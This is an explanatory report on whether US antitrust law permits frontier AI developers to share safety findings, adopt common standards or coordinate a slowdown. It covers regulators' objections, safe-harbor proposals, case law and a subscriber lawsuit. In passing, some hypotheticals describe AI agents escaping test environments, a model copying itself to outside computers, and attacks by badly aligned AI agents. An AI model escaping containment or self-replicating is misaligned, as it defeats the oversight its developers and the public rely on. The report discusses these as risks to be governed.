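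Less than a month before the Georgetown event, Ferguson called competition among AI developers "pretty ferocious" at a forum in Aspen, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He pointed to the nearly weekly release of new models by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. He wouldn't say whether four or five major developers were enough, but he thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling. He saw larger risks in chips, energy and construction, where a monopolist could squeeze the developers that depend on it.

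This view fits his later suspicion better than it may seem. A coordinated slowdown would reduce the rapid release of models, which he had cited as proof of healthy competition. Falling costs would also give the leaders a motive to seek protection, because more companies could soon catch up with them. On the other hand, companies in ferocious competition don't yet have much of an established position to protect. And if the main bottlenecks are chips and power, new safety rules may add little to the obstacles a newcomer already faces.

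Ferguson's clearest precedent concerns a 2023 agreement between California's air regulator and four manufacturers with about 99% of the US market for heavy trucks. The regulator changed its emission requirements, and the manufacturers promised to comply with them whatever the courts decided. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025), the promise included selling only zero-emission vehicles in California from model year 2036. The firm quotes the FTC as saying that antitrust law takes "the dimmest possible view" of agreements to restrict output.

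The manufacturers committed to end the agreement, and the FTC closed its investigation in August 2025. The *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) says that these commitments and steps by other federal regulators achieved the agency's aims. In his own statement, Ferguson wrote that some such decisions may have been well-intentioned, "although I doubt it", and that environmental and social goals "can never justify unlawful collusion".

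The truck agreement served a public benefit by combining a regulation with a promise by incumbents to sell less of something, so Ferguson's alarm in 2026 is unsurprising. But the truck makers had no exemption from Congress, while Amodei was openly asking for permission. Collusion that Congress has authorized is lawful, at least under federal law. The truck case therefore shows what Ferguson thinks of such agreements under current law, but not why Congress shouldn't change that law.

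### Other objections that September

Two Republican senators rejected an exemption on the same day as Ferguson's remarks, at a Judiciary Committee hearing with the director of the FBI. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026) reproduces Politico's report of their remarks. Cruz accused AI executives of using talk of destroying the world to "lock in our monopoly status" and keep innovators from challenging them. He called this lunacy and suggested that companies about to destroy the world should simply stop. His argument is the same as Ferguson's, but he words it more harshly and assumes the companies are insincere.

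Senator Josh Hawley went further than Ferguson, saying "there is no world in which I will consent" to an exemption for three or four of the most powerful companies in history. Hawley supports some AI regulation. In 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems for federal evaluation. His objection to an exemption would therefore stand even if the companies dropped their requests for new rules, whereas Ferguson's remarks do not rule out an exemption in that case. The senators' opposition also matters more in practice than Ferguson's, because they can vote on an exemption.

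Two days earlier, David Sacks had objected both to a cartel and to replacing product liability with an approval process. Some coverage treats these separate objections as one.

An exemption from liability, often called a liability shield, protects a company from suits over harm its product does. For example, if an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital might sue the developer for the damage. Amodei's waiver would not affect that suit, because the waiver is an exemption from antitrust law. An antitrust case would be one in which two developers agree to delay their new models and are sued by subscribers who say they paid too much for old ones.

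Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's reported comments mostly concern liability and the companies' freedom to stop. On September 15 he told Congress that the United States needs more open-source AI models to compete with China, according to Revell's Fox Business article, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026). Anyone can build on an open model, so he shares Ferguson's wish for more challengers to the leading companies. Two days later, KTRH's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026) reported his view that the companies can slow down without anyone's help. Sacks and Cruz had said much the same, and the companies answer all three with the collective action argument.

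The following week Bessent said that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies. "We cannot absolve you of responsibility," he said, according to the Fortune report *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). That position is compatible with a waiver for safety talks, because the companies would remain responsible for whatever their models did.

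## Two other answers: official guidance, or public rules in place of company agreements

Many people who oppose an antitrust exemption don't share the rest of Ferguson's view. Some antitrust lawyers think current law already lets AI companies do a good deal of safety work together, and that the FTC and the Justice Department should explain how much it allows. Other critics want elected officials to set limits on AI development by law, so that the companies don't need an agreement with each other.

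### What antitrust specialists told the Chamber of Commerce

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, asked antitrust experts about AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) gave them two options: that existing principles are enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a plain restraint on competition, or that companies need "an exemption or guidance" because such agreements are legally risky whatever the motive. Several experts wrote their own answers instead of choosing one, because an exemption and guidance are very different.

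Most of them opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can fix an outdated statute. A third wanted Congress to stay out but wished for more confidence in today's agencies. Of the seven answers the Chamber quotes, only one clearly leaves room for an exemption.

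In *The Prompt* (July 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce described its panel as senior enforcers from seven administrations, but it didn't name the experts or give their number, so it's unclear how many people "most" refers to. A business lobby has no obvious reason to exaggerate opposition to an exemption for businesses, though many of the Chamber's members buy AI services and might lose from a slowdown. The experts were also choosing a legal tool and weren't judging how dangerous AI is, a question that matters a great deal to Amodei's case.

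More basically, one expert expected the ordinary rule of reason to handle legitimate safety cooperation, but another doubted that the law lets agencies or courts excuse a loss of competition because of a gain in safety. The second expert also feared that doing so would invite the same excuse for many other social goals. If the second expert is right, agencies could approve shared testing methods fairly easily but would struggle to approve an agreement to release models later.

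### Cooperation that present law probably allows

Evan Miller, of the law firm V&E, thinks frontier AI companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes existing routes that differ in how much protection and oversight they bring. Routes with more protection often bring more oversight. Two companies can quietly compare test methods without official approval or oversight, but if they want the Justice Department's opinion, they have to show it their plans.

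Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, has made the most detailed proposals. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), he judged several kinds of cooperation unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. Companies could attack each other's models to find weaknesses, share reports of safety incidents or jointly build models for testing. The antitrust risk rises if they exchange planned release dates or prices. Access to a rival's unreleased model could also be a problem, because a company might infer the rival's commercial plans from it.

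OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, but they used only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests they may have done this because they feared regulators. Throughout the paper, he worries that companies will avoid lawful cooperation because they can't be sure it is lawful.

He therefore wants the agencies to publish a safe harbor, a set of conditions under which they would not normally object to an agreement. Their joint guidelines of 2000 had two such "safety zones". One covered competitors whose combined market share was no more than 20%. The other covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it.

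If there were five comparable AI developers, two could do research together inside the second zone, because three others would remain outside the project. If a third joined, only two would remain and the zone would no longer cover the project. A safety effort meant to include every frontier company could never qualify. Felstead accepts that the old limits would probably not help these companies, and proposes a new safe harbor for safety research or a promise to judge such research under the rule of reason.

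He also proposes two changes by Congress:

- An existing law on joint research excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could admit pauses that respond to a specific danger, through a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review.
- Congress could copy an existing exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would exempt the exchange of "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk", if the purpose is to prevent, investigate or mitigate that risk.

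The second proposal is a narrow antitrust exemption, so Felstead is closer to Amodei's position than most of the Chamber's experts are. The institute's draft may resemble what Amodei's waiver would look like as a statute, since it covers exchanges of information but does not expressly cover agreements to delay a model.

The institute would let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise allow. Companies would be protected from treble damages but not from such an order. This partly answers Ferguson's fear that executives would use safety talks as cover for collusion, but investigators would still have to find out what the executives had discussed.

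### How a company gets an answer in advance

A company that doesn't want to wait for new guidelines can ask about its own plan. At the Justice Department the procedure works as follows:

1. The company writes to the Antitrust Division and describes what it intends to do. The division considers only proposed conduct, not conduct already under way.
2. The company hands over the relevant facts and documents. The division can ask for more and make its own inquiries.
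3. The division gives one of three answers: it does not presently intend to sue, it declines to state its intentions, or it will sue if the company goes ahead.
4. The division publishes the request and its answer.

The department can still change its mind after giving a favorable answer. Felstead cites a court ruling that a present intention not to act is not the same as future immunity. Companies have some reassurance about prison and fines because, according to the department's regulation, the division has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared when the company had disclosed its plans fully and truthfully.

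The FTC's procedure for advisory opinions is similar. The commissioners may answer a question themselves if it is new and substantial or of significant public interest, and FTC staff can answer others. The commissioners' opinion protects a company somewhat better than a business review letter does. If they later withdraw it, they will not proceed against the company for following their advice in good faith, provided that it had disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly. Staff opinions do not include this assurance.

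Neither answer binds other plaintiffs. Both procedures cover only future conduct, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could use them to ask about the next stage, but not to clear the talks they had already held by mid-September.

The procedure proved helpful during the pandemic. In March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer urgent questions about public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information. On April 4 the Justice Department told five competing medical distributors by letter, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, that it did not intend to challenge their joint work on supplies of protective equipment and medicines. The distributors were helping federal emergency and health officials find supplies and send them where they were most needed. Such coordination among rivals could normally raise antitrust concerns. The distributors promised not to use the arrangement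 to raise prices or reduce output, and to limit it to what the emergency required.

So the department can move quickly when the government wants companies to cooperate. AI companies that shared warnings about dangerous model behavior could make a similar request, particularly if federal officials took part. A coordinated slowdown is a much harder case. The distributors cooperated to get more supplies to hospitals. AI companies would be agreeing to hold products back, which is close to what the distributors promised not to do.

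In his 2025 paper, Felstead saw no legal barrier to AI companies making such a request. He suggested that they might have held back because they feared the department would decline to state its intentions, leaving them with more uncertainty and perhaps an investigation.

An official answer could be useful even if it didn't remove all the legal risk. In the earlier example, companies A and B refused to sign a slowdown agreement because each had a 30% chance of losing a $30 billion lawsuit. Both would sign if that chance fell below about 27%, because the expected legal cost would then be less than the $8 billion that each gains by slowing down together instead of racing. A letter that helped persuade a judge to hear the companies' full defense might lower the chance that far, but it would help little if the judge ruled the agreement per se illegal anyway.

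### The agencies' unfinished guidelines

The two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024, shortly before President Biden left office. Felstead notes that Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into what should replace them. In the Justice Department's announcement, Ferguson said the withdrawal was "made entirely out of spite and resentment" and had left millions of businesses "in the dark". Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's Antitrust Division, said that collaborations that help competition are "not only permissible but also encouraged".

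The agencies asked which topics needed guidance and gave algorithmic pricing, data sharing and joint licensing as examples. They later extended the deadline for replies from April 24 to May 21, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Several respondents raised AI safety, according to Felstead. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, asked for greater certainty about four kinds of AI collaboration, one of which was coordination on standards, safety testing and making systems work together.

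On July 1 the agencies were still revising the guidelines, and several of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that month wanted safe harbors back. One recommended reviving a 1996 health care policy that lawyers in many other industries had relied on for nearly three decades. Under that policy, hospitals could normally take part in a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five hospitals contributed to each figure, and none supplied more than a quarter of it. These conditions make it hard for a hospital to tell what a particular rival is charging now.

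They would not transfer easily to AI. A report that an AI agent has escaped its test environment is most useful within hours, and other developers need to know which model it was and how it got out. A safe harbor for such reports would have to restrict what they cover instead of how recent they are. It might allow technical details of the escape but exclude the model's new planned release date.

In mid-September a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Two months later the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance. Ferguson could provide it without contradicting his Georgetown remarks, because guidelines on lawful cooperation would not exempt anyone from the law. His record on guidance is closer to the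 experts' view than his alarm over exemptions might suggest.

The AI companies' best reply is that they have already asked for guidance and can't rely on it. Felstead records that Anthropic urged regulators in 2024 to explain what safety coordination the law permits. Specialists were still making the same request more than two years later. The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines after 24 years, and even good guidelines would not have stopped subscribers from suing four AI companies in September.

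This reply is strong where the companies want to agree on the pace of development, but weaker for incident reports and testing methods, because a plaintiff would have trouble proving that these had cost customers anything. A company that says it needs a waiver for such work should be able to explain why it hasn't first asked either agency about a specific plan.

### Limits set by elected government

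One of the Chamber's experts rejected an exemption for a different reason, writing that the major developers had already shown they lack the right incentives. The expert said the best policy was "a system of ex ante regulation of AI", meaning rules that apply before harm occurs. Several writers made similar arguments that autumn.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They still want safety talks to go ahead, under a suitable structure, as a stopgap until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

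When rivals meet in a trade association, a lawyer commonly approves the agenda, attends the meeting and stops any discussion of prices or future products. AI companies could do the same and also invite a government official. These precautions make it easier to prove that the talks were lawful, but they don't protect companies that reach an unlawful agreement.

In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Timothy Noah (2026) argues for regulating AI without letting the regulated companies choose the rules. He calls Trump "a fool" for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. His article appeared under the label "regulatory capture", a theory that Ferguson also relies on, though Ferguson infers from it that officials should be wary of new rules. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*,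 likewise wants to make sure that AI developers' decisions serve the public interest.

Karpf gives the fullest account of why Anthropic in particular should not write the rules. He believes that Amodei means what he says, but argues that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the AI race and reportedly telling investors of a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals if they get in its way. On that view, Amodei's sincerity would not prevent this, because the pressure on him will grow as the company does.

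Karpf tests this on the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If it paid evaluators on that scale, they would depend on the company they were checking. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work, Karpf expects they would eventually apply for jobs there. He is reminded of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

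The banking example suggests a partial solution. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its money from fees the banks pay. But its examiners work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them or end their access. AI companies could pay for evaluators in the same way. Evaluators could still hope for a better-paid job at the company later, a problem bank supervision also has.

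Amodei's plan already partly matches Karpf's position, since Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. The remaining dispute is mostly over who appoints the evaluators and who can overrule them. Under a voluntary program, Anthropic keeps more of that power than a bank has over its examiners.

### Agreement and disagreement with Ferguson

These writers share Ferguson's distrust of an exemption for companies that also hope to shape the rules, but they disagree with him about regulation. Ferguson welcomes fierce competition among AI developers, while Karpf considers the same race for customers and investors "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". If competition makes AI more dangerous, protecting it is not enough. Someone has to restrain it, and Karpf wants the government to do so. He also cites the view of Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair,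 that the agency could do far more to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

The gap is narrower than it looks, because Ferguson accepts that Congress has to set the rules for AI. But he doesn't want Congress to act early, and a slowdown would require an early, binding limit.

Felstead points out that such a limit would largely remove the antitrust problem, because developers that obey a statute are not conspiring. The companies could also campaign for the statute together, since the Supreme Court has long held that antitrust law does not punish competitors for jointly petitioning the government. They would still need to avoid privately agreeing to slow down in the meantime.

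But a public rule does not necessarily protect customers. Suppose the town orders its two bakeries to bake less and forbids anyone else to open one. Customers then pay as much for bread as if the owners had made a secret pact. The compulsory hygiene inspector costs the bakeries money but doesn't change the price of bread. So what a rule restricts matters as well as who writes it. A safety test that any developer can pass is more like the inspector, while a cap on the number of new models is more like the order to bake less. If a rule is bad, the town's voters can at least replace the officials who wrote it, but they can't replace the bakery owners.

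The companies' best reply to these critics is that they are asking for public rules too. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, counting state laws in California, New York and Illinois among the existing foundations. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei's second essay proposed a legal "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic was already running a 14-day version internally. On this account, the waiver would let the companies start safety work before Congress acts, and the critics have to explain what should happen until then.

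Amodei feared a large attack by badly aligned AI agents as early as March 2027, and Congress may well take longer than that to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. This reply works better against critics who would simply wait than against Hanley and Rao, who offer an interim arrangement.

Elected officials would also need a workable rule to enact. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody yet knows what pacing means or how to implement it, and that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a better one first. Legislators will probably need the companies' help with the details, because the companies know most about how their models behave in testing. The companies therefore have another reason to expect to help write the rules. This is also another reason for Karpf and Noah to want independent experts involved.

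## Would a coordinated slowdown break antitrust law?

The answer depends more on what AI companies promise each other than on how far they slow down. A company that decides on its own to hold back a model does not violate Section 1, but companies that sign a pact to hold back their models together probably do. Several arrangements fall between these two, and no American court has ruled on any of them.

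### Pausing alone, through an auditor or under a pact

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that ties pauses to the results of safety tests. Felstead, who analyzes its antitrust risks, summarizes it in five steps:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and publishes no related research.
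3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work once they meet set safety thresholds.

Suppose company A finds that its new model can copy itself to outside computers, and stops work on it. Companies B and C, which are training similar models, hear about this and stop too. A's pause raises no antitrust problem, since any company may delay a faulty product. But customers of B and C must wait for better models even though neither company's model has failed a test. Whether B and C acted lawfully depends on why they stopped.

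In the voluntary version of the scheme, B and C make no promises. Each hears of A's failure and decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk here because Section 1 requires an agreement. That remains true even if B correctly guesses that C will stop, because courts don't treat rivals as conspirators just for watching and matching each other. The practical weakness is that C is free to carry on. Felstead points to the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI labs to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

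Alaga and Schuett also describe a version in which the companies share an auditor. Each company signs its own contract with the auditor, who tests its models, and promises to stop if its model fails or if the auditor reports that a rival's model has failed. The companies sign nothing with each other. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct pact, especially if the auditor is independent and applies objective tests without discretion. But one company's failed test still reduces its rivals' output.

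Developers that sign separate contracts may still be found to have agreed with each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as addressees and asked each to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely went along, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them because each knew that the plan needed the others' cooperation. An auditor's contract that took effect only when every major developer had signed would invite the same inference.

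The promise to stop after a rival's failure is easiest to justify if the models share the fault. Suppose one of a town's two bakeries finds poison in its flour. Closing both until someone has tested the flour protects customers if the bakeries buy from the same mill, but otherwise closing the second bakery deprives the town of bread without making anyone safer. A narrow definition of "similar" models would therefore help the companies in court.

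Under a binding pact, the companies would promise each other to have their models tested, to report failures and to pause. Felstead considers the antitrust risk substantial. The companies would be agreeing to limit the supply of their products, and a court might hold that per se illegal.

OpenAI's charter shows how one company's decision can become a joint one. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The charter defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Felstead reasons that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but that the other project would presumably have to accept its help. If the two companies then negotiated terms, they might have an agreement to restrict output.

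| Design | What each company promises | Antitrust risk | Main practical weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each company pauses alone | Nothing | Low | Rivals can carry on |
| Common auditor | To pause when the auditor reports its own or a rival's failure | Uncertain | Every major developer must accept the same auditor |
| Binding pact | To pause together with its rivals | High | The companies need penalties against cheating |
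| Pause required by statute | Nothing; it obeys the law | None from obeying | Congress has to act |

### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

Price fixers usually meet in secret and leave little on paper, so plaintiffs often struggle to prove that they agreed at all. AI companies that wanted a pause to last would have to coordinate openly and document their agreement. Felstead observes that the commitment, notice, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

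B will stop only if it can rely on C to stop, so it wants C's commitment in writing. A plaintiff could use that document to prove that the companies had an agreement, which is the hardest part of the case. The notice requirement would add a dated message each time A tells its rivals about a failed test and they respond by stopping work, and verification would add reports on whether each company has kept its promise. The penalties look worst, because a contract that makes A pay its rivals billions for developing a better model closely resembles a cartel's rulebook. In the earlier example, A could earn $2 billion more by secretly racing while B held back, so the penalty for cheating had to be larger than that.

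Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Rivals need those details before they can trust a pause, but the same details would also be useful to a plaintiff in an antitrust suit.

Developers can also allow verification without making a joint promise. Anthropic, without waiting for a rival to do the same, invited outside evaluators, who may publish what they find. If every developer did this, one could see that another was being careful and decide for itself to be careful too. The companies would still face no penalty for cheating, so this might work for a pause of a few weeks but is unlikely to hold for the year or two that Amodei wants.

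A public promise to pause if others do is riskier because it resembles an offer. Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so. The FTC can challenge an invitation to collude under its own statute even if nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. The company's chief executive had told analysts on a call the terms on which Valassis would end a price war with its only rival. A similar case against Anthropic would be hard to make, since Anthropic wasn't proposing higher prices and Amodei asked openly for the government's permission. But the Valassis case shows that making an offer to a rival in public doesn't make it lawful.

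### Sharing safety findings and setting common standards

Companies can exchange safety findings without promising to slow down. If company A tells company B how a model escaped its test environment, B can fix its own models and both can keep competing for customers. Courts generally judge such exchanges under the rule of reason. Felstead's list of possible collaborations also includes sharing alignment methods and pooling computing power for safety tests, which could help smaller developers. Some of this already happens. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, announced an agreement to share information.

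An agreement can break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. Felstead gives the example of two leading developers that agree on a minimum price for their safest models to fund more safety research. A court could treat this as price fixing even if the developers were sincere.

Common standards carry more risk than shared findings because they govern what companies do. Suppose the developers agree on how to test whether a model can break out of a sealed environment, and each publishes its results. Customers learn more about the products, and each company still chooses its own release date. If the developers also agree not to release any model that fails, they have limited supply. This is less severe than a fixed delay, since a company can release its model once it is safe enough to pass, but competitors are still agreeing on what they may sell.

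How companies adopt a standard also matters. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects wires in buildings, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical safety code. They recruited people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. Plastic lost by four votes, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against Allied Tube. The justices accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition if the association relies on expert judgment and keeps members with a financial interest from biasing the result. AI companies that wrote a release test without outside experts or smaller rivals would have trouble meeting those conditions.

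Felstead asks whether a common auditor might qualify as a standard-setting organization. A federal statute requires courts to apply the rule of reason to such organizations when they develop standards. To qualify, the auditor would have to use open and balanced procedures with a right of appeal. Even then, the statute would protect the auditor but not the companies that took part, which are the more likely targets of a lawsuit.

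### Can the companies argue that safety justifies a slowdown?

The companies would first have to persuade a judge to apply the rule of reason instead of treating their agreement as illegal per se. They would then have to show that safety is a kind of benefit that courts count under the rule of reason.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to an output limit. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs American college sports, had limited how many football games its members could show on television and how often any one team could appear, and two universities sued. The Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se, because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". It made an exception here since colleges can't stage a football season without agreeing on some things, such as the number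 of players and the size of the field. The association still lost, because its television plan reduced the number of televised games and raised their price, and colleges didn't need the plan to play football.

AI companies can't easily use that exception, because they have sold chatbots for years without any agreement on pace. Felstead mentions that a court might also apply the rule of reason because judges lack experience with the arrangement. The court said in *NCAA* that it was not relying on inexperience. But in *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), it had written that courts should condemn a practice per se only after considerable experience with it, and no court has any experience with pauses that depend on an AI safety test.

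The main obstacle to the second argument is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, so members would not discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would produce shoddy work and endanger public health and safety. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition generally serves the public, so the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession.

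The court reasoned the same way in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about limits on benefits for college athletes. It noted that it had repeatedly refused to excuse restraints merely because they served important social goals, and it told the NCAA to take such arguments to Congress. Amodei's request for a waiver largely follows that advice, although the court meant that Congress should change the law before companies restrain competition.

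Felstead's best argument that AI is different is that its risks are catastrophic, widespread, and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from an AI company. This alone doesn't distinguish AI from engineering, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. Two other differences support the companies' case more strongly. First, a pause can be much narrower than the engineers' ban, which applied equally to simple and complicated projects, and to inexperienced and sophisticated clients. A pause under Alaga and Schuett's scheme would affect only models with a specific danger and would end once the developers had dealt with it. Second, the possible harm is far larger than any court could make the companies pay for afterwards.

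The companies could also argue that safety benefits competition. Suppose many hospitals refuse to use AI agents because they can't tell which ones are safe. A common test they trust would bring them into the market, and developers would then compete for their business. Courts weigh such benefits under the rule of reason. But this benefit justifies the test better than the pause, because developers could publish the results and let hospitals avoid the models that fail.

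With these arguments, a narrow, independently run pause has a reasonable chance of getting a full hearing, but it would not reliably win. The arguments are much weaker for a general promise to improve models more slowly, which looks more like the engineers' ban on bidding.

### Obeying a law and asking for one

Alaga and Schuett also describe a version of their scheme in which a law or regulation requires the pauses. Companies that paused would then be obeying a legal requirement rather than an agreement among themselves. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), after landlords challenged a city's limits on rents. The landlords would have broken the law if they had fixed rents among themselves, even to help their tenants, but there was no such agreement because the city had imposed the limits.

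Informal encouragement from officials does not give companies immunity from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus gasoline to support its price pointed out that government officials had known about the plan. The Supreme Court said that officials could not grant immunity by tacitly approving a scheme that Congress had not authorized. AI companies would run a similar risk if they agreed on a slowdown because a White House official had encouraged it. A statute that required safety tests also would not protect a private agreement to do more than the statute required.

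Competitors may also jointly ask the government for new rules or an exemption. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, companies don't violate the Sherman Act by seeking government action together, even if they want to eliminate their competitors. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a union and large coal companies had persuaded the secretary of labor to set a minimum wage that small mines could hardly afford for companies selling coal to a federal agency. The doctrine rests partly on the constitutional right to petition the government.

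The lobbying in *Pennington* resembles what Ferguson suspects AI companies of doing, and the court found it lawful. So even if Ferguson is right about their motives, the companies may lawfully ask for both rules that burden small rivals and an antitrust exemption. This protection does not cover sham petitions, such as a baseless lawsuit filed only to burden a rival with the cost of defending it, or private agreements that companies carry out while they wait for the government's answer. It also did not cover the steel companies in *Allied Tube*, because they had captured a vote at a private association instead of persuading officials.

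### The lawsuit over the September statements

Four paying subscribers claim in *Buist v. Anthropic* that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google have already made an unlawful agreement. They sued on September 18, 2026, in the federal court for the Northern District of California, and want to represent a nationwide class of people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. Rowley shares much of Amodei's fear, but the plaintiffs object to competitors settling safety questions among themselves. Stan notes that they don't accuse the companies of faking their safety concerns.

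The plaintiffs make a single claim, under Section 1. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Every fact in the complaint comes from an executive's public statement or a press report. Stan found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in it.

*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes the sequence of events the plaintiffs allege. Amodei made the offer in his essay on the morning of September 12. Musk endorsed it within about an hour. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier. On September 14, Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

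The plaintiffs also allege private contact. They cite the July petition, which they describe as a statement signed by executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also cite a working group of company representatives that had met regularly since then, and Lehane's confirmation that three of the companies were already cooperating. As Levine describes these allegations, neither the petition nor Lehane's statement directly implicates SpaceXAI, so the case against that company appears to rest largely on Musk's three words. If SpaceXAI is found to have joined an antitrust conspiracy, it could be liable for all of the damages, as could every other member.

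The request for a waiver is central to the complaint. According to Stan, the plaintiffs cite it as evidence of "consciousness of antitrust risk". They argue that Amodei asked for permission because the companies knew they were coordinating, and that the companies showed intent by going ahead without it. They also point out that Congress has not enacted an exemption and that no agency has ordered the companies to slow down.

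This evidence is weaker than it first appears. A careful executive may ask for permission before making any agreement because the law is unclear. Altman's reply could also be read more narrowly. Fortune reports that, after welcoming federal safety requirements, he said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption to begin "the work of providing this confidence". That could equally mean joint limits on development or inviting evaluators.

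The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption. This avoids a direct conflict with the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, but they still want to use the request as evidence. In *Pennington*, the Supreme Court said a trial judge may admit evidence of lawful petitioning if it helps to show the purpose and character of other conduct and isn't unduly prejudicial. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that other conduct.

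### The claimed harm and the remedies

Levine explains that the plaintiffs allege a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that they pay the same subscription price for a product that improves more slowly than it would under competition.

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for an AI model. If the companies had not slowed down, she would now have a better model at that price, and a model as weak as her current one would sell for $17. She therefore overpays by $3 a month, or $36 a year, which a court would triple to $108. For ten million subscribers, the award would be $1.08 billion a year. The $17 figure would be hard to establish, because an economist would have to estimate what customers would pay in a market that includes models nobody built.

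The plaintiffs say the companies agreed to slow down in September 2026. They concede that the slowdown had not yet affected any product when they sued, because new models take months to develop. But they argue that the agreement had already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release models.

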